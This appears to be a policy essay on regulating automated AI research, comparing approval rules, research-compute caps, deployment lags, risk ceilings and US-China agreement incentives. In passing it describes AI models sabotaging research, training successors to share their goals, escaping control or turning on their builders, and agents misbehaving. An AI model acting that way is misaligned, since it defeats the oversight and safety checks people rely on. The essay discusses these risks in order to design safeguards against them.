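| Incidents | Continue until a serious incident | Dangers that nobody predicted | Incidents that nobody notices or reports |

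Each of the company's models scores 8 points higher on the capability index than the one before. Models 1 and 2 stay within 20 points of Model 0, but Model 3 is 24 points above it and needs approval. The limit is then measured from Model 3, so Model 6 is the next to need approval. Including the original application, the company would file three times in the year, compared with once under a plain program authorization and six times if every generation needed approval.

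The compute limit and the ability limit each detect changes that the other can miss. If agents make training five times more compute-efficient, research compute stays the same, but the next model probably scores much higher, which the ability limit can detect. If the company triples the number of agents without improving the model, only the compute limit detects the change. The compute limit should therefore cover the whole research program, not only training runs.

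The limit on methods is the hardest to write. A list of forbidden methods will omit whatever the agents invent next, and a list of permitted ones, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would block a program whose purpose is to find new methods. The authorization could instead name the features its safeguards depend on. For example, it could require approval for any method that stops monitors from reading a model's written reasoning.

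A limit based on incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong. It would have required a new approval after the break-in at Hugging Face but would not have prevented the break-in. It also gives the company a reason to define "incident" narrowly, so evaluators inside the company should be able to report incidents directly.

### Medical software and nuclear plants

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A maker can then update its software after approval without a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

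Suppose a company sells software that finds tumors in chest scans and plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would set the lowest acceptable detection rate before the retraining began, and the company could not use the plan to release an update that fell below that rate. It also could not use the plan to release a change that the plan does not describe, such as a version for children. That change would fall under the ordinary rule, which requires a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

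The maker first judges for itself whether a change is covered, and the FDA may learn of a mistake only from an inspection or a complaint. If a change needed approval, selling the device without it is illegal, and the agency can seek a recall or a court order to stop sales.

An AI authorization could copy the practice of setting a test in advance. For example, it might let a new model join the research only if the company's monitors catch at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts that testers tell the model to make. The list of planned changes would be harder to copy, because automated research is supposed to produce changes that nobody has thought of yet.

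Under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule for American nuclear plants, whether a change needs approval depends on its effect on the plant's safety analysis, so the rule needs no such list. According to the text in the eCFR, an operator may make a change without a license amendment if it does not alter the license's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment failures that the plant's safety report already covers. Two cover new types of accident and equipment failures with new results. The last two cover limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material and changes to the calculation methods behind the safety report.

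The criterion on methods of calculation would be particularly useful for AI. A company would need approval before replacing the test it uses to measure its models, so it could not stay under a limit by switching to a more lenient test.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the minimal-increase standard in a 1999 revision (Federal Register, 1999). The old wording, read strictly, required approval for even a trivial increase in the probability of an accident. Under an industry guide that the NRC endorses, a minimal change may increase the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Such changes can never reach the limit, but ten of them would use up about 65% of the original margin without prior approval. An AI rule that measured each change from the last approved state would prevent this accumulation.

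Operators must keep a written evaluation of each change they make without approval and report these changes at least every 24 months, according to NRC guidance from 2001. Inspectors check a sample. If they find that a change needed approval, the NRC can cite the operator for a violation and require it to apply for an amendment or undo the change.

Sometimes equipment fails before inspectors find the flaws in an evaluation. Southern California Edison installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010, after deciding under this rule that the new design needed no prior approval beyond some narrower license amendments. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in the company's evaluation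 in 2009. A written evaluation and an inspection failed to catch the problem, even though the plant's physics was far better understood than the workings of a frontier model.

### Changes fixed in advance under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. They need another after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. When a system keeps learning after its sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

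If the provider wrongly treats a change as covered, it is selling a system without the required assessment. National authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These rules are too new to know how strictly authorities will apply them.

The Act is the weakest of these precedents for self-improvement. Providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so the changes "fixed in advance" may be ones that no outsider has reviewed. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market.

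Under all these rules, the operator decides first whether it has crossed a limit, and the regulator mostly checks later. That is tolerable when the operator can undo the change, for instance by restoring the old software. But in the example company, a model wrongly added to the research in March may have been used to build two more by July. The authorization should therefore say that if the company makes a change without the required approval, it must also stop using any later models built with the help of that change until the reviewer has examined them.

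### The research compute cap

The most detailed proposal for a single fixed limit is a cap on research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then move much of it away from making models more capable.

The company would first log every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and data, and any agents involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify each job with a mixture of AI and human judgment. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capability work. The example disclosures below are illustrations and do not describe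 a real company:

| Use of computing power | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top row includes a small amount of customer work that the company later uses for training.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. The starting date is only weeks after they published the proposal, so a real law would take effect later.

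A simple calculation shows that a delay of this size is plausible. A cut from 66% to 15% leaves the company with 4.4 times less computing power for capability research. By Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on research labor and compute, this alone would roughly halve the rate of progress, so work that would have taken a year would take two. The agents' own computing also counts toward the cap, which would reduce the number of agents the company could run. If agents did all the research and their number fell in proportion, progress would be 4.4 times slower.

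Tadepalli argues that the large role of research compute in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason to restrict it, but a cap on the *share* of compute becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If total computing power grows 2.8-fold a year, as in Ron Bodkin's model of takeoff, a company under the 15% cap would be using as much compute for capability research after about 17 months as it did before the cut. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of models' time horizons. A fixed share cuts research compute once and then lets it grow as before, whereas a fixed amount would stop it from growing. The model's assumptions rule out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it may be least reliable where self-improvement is fastest.

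Where the freed computing power goes also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cuts capability research does at most about one percentage point better. The model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it cannot show what a long delay would achieve. The result is therefore a better argument for giving safety more of the freed compute than it gets in Dean and Larsen's example, where most goes to customers, than it is an argument against a cap.

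### Auditing the cap

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against companies with a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points of all computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. They worry most about companies using computing power outside the audit or misclassifying capability work, partly because either can happen without a deliberate lie. To discourage false reports, they would put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

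Other limits need the same audit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even approval of individual training runs depends on knowing that no hidden data center is training something else.

Classification is the difficult part, as it is for the safety exemption in Anthropic's waiting period. Dean and Larsen would count a job as capability work if it has *any* positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That wording keeps companies from passing off capability work as safety work, but read strictly, it would leave little room for useful safety research. They admit there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with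 compute they have classified as something else.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid most of these judgments. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company could still do capability research with that compute, but it would pay the full cost while its rivals got the results for free. The share might start at 5% and rise to 25% if the research proved useful. However, companies may keep their best models and code out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety results less relevant to those models. Auditors could approve redactions for such cases, but this would again require individual judgments.

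### Caps compared with deployment lags

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) compares the cap with two limits on the models that do the research. Under a deployment lag, which works like the waiting period, a company may use only models that are at least a set number of months old. Under a freeze, it may never use a model above a fixed level of ability. The paper partly responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and would rather block internal use than reallocate compute.

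They consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but see a real possibility that they will change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has long-term and structural benefits. If one were much more feasible, they would support that one.

The AI Futures Project's August plan explains some of those benefits. A lag postpones when models could sabotage research or train a successor to share their goals. Like the waiting period, it also has little effect unless AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it.

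METR's time horizons show roughly how the handicap differs between a lag and a freeze. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month lag means the company's research models have about a sixth of the newest model's horizon. Under a freeze, the gap grows to 3-fold after six months, 10-fold after a year and 100-fold after two. The pressure to break the rule therefore grows under a freeze, because the company's best model becomes more and more useful for work it is not allowed to do.

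A lag may be no easier to enforce than a cap. If the lag covers both safety and capability research, an auditor does not have to tell them apart, but still has to recognize when a model is doing AI research. According to Lifland, the auditor would also have to check that models serving outside customers were not doing research that later got back to the company. The two limits work well together in a program authorization because the lag or freeze would restrict which models do the research, and the cap would restrict how much they do.

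### Fixed limits or judged risk

All the limits so far are proxies for danger, but experts could instead estimate the danger itself. In August the AI Futures Project described a ceiling on risk as its best guess at the ideal rule, but warned that it would need more preparation than the others. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

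The project supposes that, at full speed, getting from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of takeover. It hopes the ceiling could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40. A longer slowdown would need a stricter monthly ceiling to keep the same total, about 0.57% if it lasted 30 months. The project calls its threshold "enormously high" compared with the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

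The ceiling's advantage is that a company could go faster by becoming safer. It might accept a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or pay for better monitoring, because either would lower its assessed risk. If it caught a model trying to train its successor to share its own goals, it would have to withdraw the model, whereas a 15% compute cap would let it keep using the model within that limit.

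But the August plan also lists serious weaknesses. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap, by contrast, applies equally to everyone, and corruption is easier to prove when the rule is a number. The vague and changing federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 make this concern realistic.

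By November the project's blog was arguing against starting with judged risk. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes plans that require a company to halt development if auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure would decide many disputes and companies would continue with a stamp of approval. METR's October review partly supports this, because its reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on their limited abilities.

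Westover also thinks that blocking dangerous models comes too late. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous, and a promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals than slowing down now. He would start with fixed limits, such as a six-month lag or a cap on research compute at 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026, and develop better risk assessment in the meantime. The August plan similarly recommended starting with the simplest measures and left the risk ceiling for last.

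In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei favors a conditional limit, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This fits the view in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. A threshold tied to safety would let a careful company continue, whereas a cap would slow it as much as a careless one. Such a threshold would also give risk prevention time to keep up, which he argued for in September.

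Lifland disagrees mainly about how soon anyone could meet such a condition. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate. If he is right, an honest reviewer would have to refuse every sufficiently capable model for years, under enormous pressure to accept a weak safety case. If Amodei is right, a fixed cap would keep delaying useful models after companies had learned to make them safe.

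An authorization could use both kinds of rule by letting reviewers tighten the fixed limits but not loosen them. For example, the example company's research compute could never exceed 15%, but a reviewer who found weak monitoring could lower the limit to 5% or withdraw a model. The fixed limits would still apply if a reviewer were captured or overworked. However, the company could not earn a higher limit by becoming safer, at least until the legislature trusted risk assessments enough to change the law.

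## Approval burden and the incentive to break an international agreement

A government can fine a company that skips an approval, but no court can reliably penalize China or the United States for doing the same. An international agreement therefore lasts only while each side thinks it is worth keeping. Slow approvals make an agreement less likely to last, because the longer one side waits for approval, the more the other can gain by cheating.

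### When cheating pays

In a simple model, a country keeps to the agreement while

*G* < *p* × *C*

Here *G* is what the country would gain by skipping approval, *p* is the chance that others detect it, and *C* is what it would lose if they did. Both *G* and *C* can be measured in months of lead, where one month is the progress a developer normally makes in a month without approvals.

Suppose China and the United States agree that each new model generation needs a 30-day approval, and that developers in both countries take 60 days to build a generation. The rule lengthens each cycle from 60 days to 90, so a country that obeys makes eight months of progress in a year. A country that secretly skips approval makes twelve, four more than if it had obeyed. If it would lose ten months of lead by getting caught, perhaps because the other country would drop the rule too and cut off the violator's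 supply of chips, obeying is the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 40%.

With a cycle of *T* days and an approval time of *L* days, the gain from a year of cheating is 12 × *L* / (*T* + *L*) months. The table keeps the ten-month penalty and shows what happens when approvals get slower or research gets faster:

| Approval time | Gain with a 60-day cycle | Detection chance needed | Gain with a 30-day cycle | Detection chance needed |
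|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.3 months | 13% | 2.3 months | 23% |
| 30 days | 4 months | 40% | 6 months | 60% |
| 60 days | 6 months | 60% | 8 months | 80% |
| 90 days | 7.2 months | 72% | 9 months | 90% |

If the agreement required a 30-day approval for every two-day experiment in a series, a party that skipped the approvals would gain more than eleven months. That gain exceeds the penalty, so the party would be better off cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

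The table understates the effect of faster research, because a month of research also produces more progress. With 30-day approvals, the cheat ends the year two generations ahead if the research cycle takes 60 days, and six ahead if it takes 30. Doubling the speed of research therefore triples the gain in generations, while a penalty such as lost trade might stay the same.

The model also overestimates the gain, because research can continue while approval is pending. But governments act on the gain they expect, and a government that expects its rival to cheat has an extra reason to cheat first.

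A government that thinks an unapproved model might escape its control should subtract that risk from *G*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident in their owner's country, but thinks AI systems built in a race would more likely than not turn on their builders. A government that agreed with him would need much less policing than one that thought the danger was hype and calculated *G* from the lead alone.

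### Who carries the burden

A capability threshold applies to the leader first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capabilities. Suppose the lead is six months and American developers have just reached a threshold that triggers a 30-day approval of each generation. The Americans slow to two-thirds of their previous speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. When the Chinese developers reach the threshold six months later, they are only four months of progress behind.

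From then on both sides work under the same rule, and American developers still reach every later milestone six months before their rivals. The threshold therefore sets the leader back less than it first appears to. But an American president would watch the gap shrink for six months without knowing whether China would then start filing. If nobody could pass the threshold, the follower would catch up completely.

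A per-run rule starts on the same day for everyone who trains at scale, but it burdens the country with more chips more heavily, because that country will have more runs above the compute threshold. A follower that distills its rival's models needs less computing power and may stay below the threshold. The rule's advantage is a higher *p*, because inspectors can compare a declared run with the number of chips and how long they ran.

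With one 30-day approval a year, a program authorization would delay a country by only about a month, so a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter a country that only wanted to avoid the wait. However, a country would gain much more by exceeding the authorization, for instance by letting agents grade their own training when it is authorized only to have people do it. A foreign inspector would have to find that change among tens of thousands of experiments. Even without a hostile government to deal with, American officials took ten years to notice that an FBI search filter fell under the rules of their own surveillance program.

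### Lenient approvers and exposed secrets

A country can also gain an advantage without breaking the agreement, leaving no violation to detect, if its reviewer answers faster than a rival's. If both countries work for 60 days between reviews and pause during each one, a country with three-day reviews gets about 3.4 more months of working time a year than a rival with 30-day reviews.

This problem arises in *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal, called Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and lets the other countries see what those companies are doing. Kokotajlo says his team's biggest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He imagines a Chinese company developing a way for AI to learn on the job that would also break many existing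 safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator thinks the work is fine, the United States can complain, impose tariffs or, in an extreme case, threaten to destroy China's newer chips. Work that is worrying but not terrifying would probably continue.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead requires inspectors from both powers to approve each run. That removes the lenient approver but lets each side slow the other down. If American inspectors took 60 days to review a Chinese file, Chinese inspectors would probably start taking just as long to review American ones.

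Foreign review also exposes secrets. A rival may learn how to build the model from a file containing its training code and data. If the file reveals a method worth three months of progress, the applicant loses three months of its lead, however quickly the approval arrives. The AI Futures Project expects that the two countries may demand more access to each other's companies than a domestic auditor would need, and that they would find it harder to agree on the auditors.

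Plan A would make frontier research public while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China", because the United States would give up its lead in methods. In exchange, it would lock in some of its advantage in computing power. One critic in the online discussion of the plan would rather keep research secret and station American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another commenter objected that if the labs discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret.

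Some checks reveal much less. Wang's fingerprints, for example, would let a foreign inspector confirm that a company had waited, but not that its model was safe, so they are better suited to verifying a waiting period than an approval.

### How much delay the United States could afford

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. This is longer than the current American lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, and a halt would leave less to copy. The project concludes that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, but years and perhaps decades through an international agreement.

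By that estimate, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day waiting period seems to fit within the margin, while the one-year delay that Dean and Larsen estimate for a 15% cap on research compute would use up all of it. The comparison is rough, since a slower United States would still produce some methods for China to copy. The project also says the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but that requires knowing in time.

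In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks people worry too much about those few months. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. Greenblatt's formula gives about 1.8 if research compute is the only difference. An American lab could therefore spend months on safety and security and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips.

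Chips not used for research could run AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. If China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, they would have 0.5 and 8.5 units left, a ratio of 17 to 1. But American companies compete with one another. If five of them each spent half a unit, the ratio would fall to 13 to 1, which is still a large advantage.

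Other estimates of the overall ratio vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, or about 6.4 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the ratio at 10 to 1 and growing.

Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not delay progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. These setbacks show that haste can cause delays and other harm, but not that an approval rule would have prevented them with less disruption. His point about theft is stronger. A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the weights, and slower development would give companies time to improve security.

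He considers several objections to the argument from computing power. One is that China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies remain divided. In the example with one unit against nine, each of five equal American companies would have 1.8 units and the Chinese project would have one. The American advantage in research speed would then fall to about 1.3 times by Greenblatt's formula, leaving much less room for delay.

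Export controls, which the nine-to-one ratio depends on, might also fail while the United States is slowing down. It could also lose its lead by accident, which is a realistic worry because capabilities are hard to measure.

Counting AI workers also ignores differences in their ability. Nine times as many agents would be very useful for writing software or checking it for flaws, but they might not make up for being a generation behind if the rival's model could find an attack that none of them recognized.

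### How Plan A tries to deter cheating

Plan A addresses all three terms of the model, starting with the gain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centers, whose size and electricity use make them hard to hide. The planners think these steps would account for 98.5% of chips. Those chips would go to licensed data centers open to the other side's auditors.

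A country might hide the other 1.5% of the chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, which the planners estimate would take more than a decade. That figure seems at least plausible under Greenblatt's formula. With the same researchers and 1.5% of the chips, progress runs at about 15% of normal speed, so one year's work takes six to seven years. If agents do all the research and their number also falls to 1.5%, the same work takes 67 years. The calculation fails if someone discovers a method that needs far fewer chips.

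Kokotajlo responds to people who fear small hidden projects by arguing that if one of them could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open data centers could do it in a few months, so racing without an agreement would be even more dangerous. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make a hidden project any easier to find.

The plan would make logs from research data centers public as the work happens, to raise the chance of detection. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could do a lot of forbidden work between visits. A company that builds one model every 61 days would be about halfway through a model after a month, but if automation shortened the cycle to 10 days, it could build three before the auditors returned. Public logs would also let rival companies, which have a strong incentive to find fault, look for dangerous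 work that a few officials might miss.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and the later cost at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

The plan's penalty for breaking the agreement is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the data centers that the other had built since the agreement began. New chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo isn't attached to Mongolia or Canada as hosts and expects that other countries would want the investment and influence.

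Rodriguez, who interviewed him, raised an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. A country that launches nuclear weapons can expect retaliation, but a country that breaks Plan A might escape punishment, since destroying its chips would invite the destruction of the punisher's own. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, that price would rise. The model should therefore include the chance *q* that the other side carries out its threat:

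*G* < *p* × *q* × *C*

If a country that cheats has an 80% chance of being detected, a 50% chance of being punished once detected, and a penalty of ten months, its expected loss is four months. A 30-day approval in a 60-day cycle would be enough for cheating to break even.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments would tolerate moderately dangerous work. He wants destruction to be so costly that nobody would threaten it over a tariff, and he thinks a country facing something terrifying would still go through with it. He argues that even if a bluff succeeded, the world would have had several calmer years to study the risks. His team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%.

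### Unused chips

The longer an agreement lasts, the more dangerous its collapse can be. The AI Futures Project uses the term "dry tinder" for computing power that countries have built but may not use for research. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year away from superintelligence when the deal starts in 2029. By 2033 it has many more chips and might need only a month to get there if the deal ends. This estimate is reasonable if AI agents do nearly all the research, because ten times as many chips would then shorten a year of work to about five weeks.

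The gain from leaving therefore grows each year, even if the rule never changes. A severe cap on research compute has the same effect, because most of the chips serve customers and a government could switch them to research once it left the agreement. Under an approval rule that lets most research proceed, a government gains less by leaving, which is another argument for keeping approvals quick. Destroying the newer chips would deal with the problem, if governments were willing to do it.

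Davidson would restrict new data centers and allow methods to improve, so that fewer chips accumulate. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version because countries can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also wants the chips for safety research and economic growth.

Plan A expects the deal to break down eventually, so it proposes using the time the deal provides as well as extending it. Past arms control deals give mixed evidence on how long such agreements last. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

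### Would rivals accept the burden?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that studies internet policy, argues that states would not comply with an international agreement to pause. They would have a strong incentive to break the agreement and would not want foreigners inspecting their software and hardware, and nobody could force a large state to comply. Much of this argument also applies to strict approvals. The group adds that experts already know roughly what a verification body should do, and that the hard part is getting rival governments to commit to one.

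*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reaches a similar conclusion. It points out that inspectors can see a missile silo, whereas companies can train AI in private data centers and improve algorithms without any outward sign. Thousands of startups and academic labs also work on AI. Models would probably pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. American companies also increasingly deploy their models on classified military networks.

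Frontier training needs a lot of chips, which answers the point about startups. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers, so an agreement can ignore most small developers for some years. Classified work is a harder problem. A government that refused to let foreign inspectors into those data centers would leave a gap in the agreement, however good the monitoring elsewhere.

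Political willingness can change quickly, as the Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic's models showed. In about 100 war games that Kokotajlo's team has run, players acting for the two governments have often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had gone out of control. The players acted under the organizers' assumptions, so the games are weak evidence about real governments.

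### Who gains from asking for rules

Approval also burdens small companies more in proportion to their size. Suppose each filing takes 500 hours of staff time. A company with 5,000 employees and 200 filings a year needs 50 people, or 1% of its staff. A company with 100 employees and 10 filings needs 2.5 people, or 2.5%. The larger company can also work on something else while it waits, but a startup may have only one model. The Fudan researchers report that analysts expect a pause to also raise barriers for newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage.

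Thresholds can exempt most small companies, though a newcomer loses the exemption just as it starts to compete at the frontier. An agreement could also help newcomers by requiring public research, as Plan A does, which would give them the leading companies' methods. A company trying to protect its position would therefore have reason to oppose that requirement.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture here means that a company shapes rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. In June, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would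 let companies slow down on their own and would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime.

Liability does not make companies wait for approval, and it creates no reviewer for them to influence. But it works mainly after somebody has suffered harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. An American court would also have little power over a secret project run by a foreign government.

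Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this suspicion even though he wants regulation. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. The Fudan researchers stress that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock offering on June 1, published its essay on a possible pause on June 4 and released two powerful models on June 9. They add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

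Amodei has answered some of this. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that matter now. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. But in the same September essay he promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". While that promise may reassure investors and American officials, it also gives critics and China a reason to ask who else would benefit from the pacing.

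A self-interested proposal can still be good, so its effects matter more than the motives behind it. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but that the public should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, similarly says people should take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Legislators, not the leading developers, should therefore set the thresholds and choose the reviewers.

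### China's positions in 2026

Chinese officials have grounds to be suspicious of an agreement. In May, Anthropic described a favorable future in which the United States tightened export controls and democracies set the rules for AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping those controls. China would have to accept slower research and fewer chips in a deal with a country that intended to stay ahead.

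Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made a deal less likely. One reason is smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all of China's chips are, it can't prove that it has declared them all. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

Beijing's first response to the September calls for a slowdown was hostile. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more constructive the next day, when he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United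 Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

China had just released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

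Trump met Xi Jinping on November 19 and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. None of these statements commits China to wait for a foreign reviewer's approval. National approvers would fit China's position better than a joint veto, but they would bring back the problem of lenient approval.

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believed in July that time was on their side. If they decide they cannot catch up with the United States, they may want a deal, because holding both countries to the same level would favor China. The United States might then be more reluctant, because it would be giving up a lead.

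The United States and China can begin some cooperation before either accepts an approval requirement. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Each government could then test how well it can check the other's declarations before its own developers have to wait for approval.
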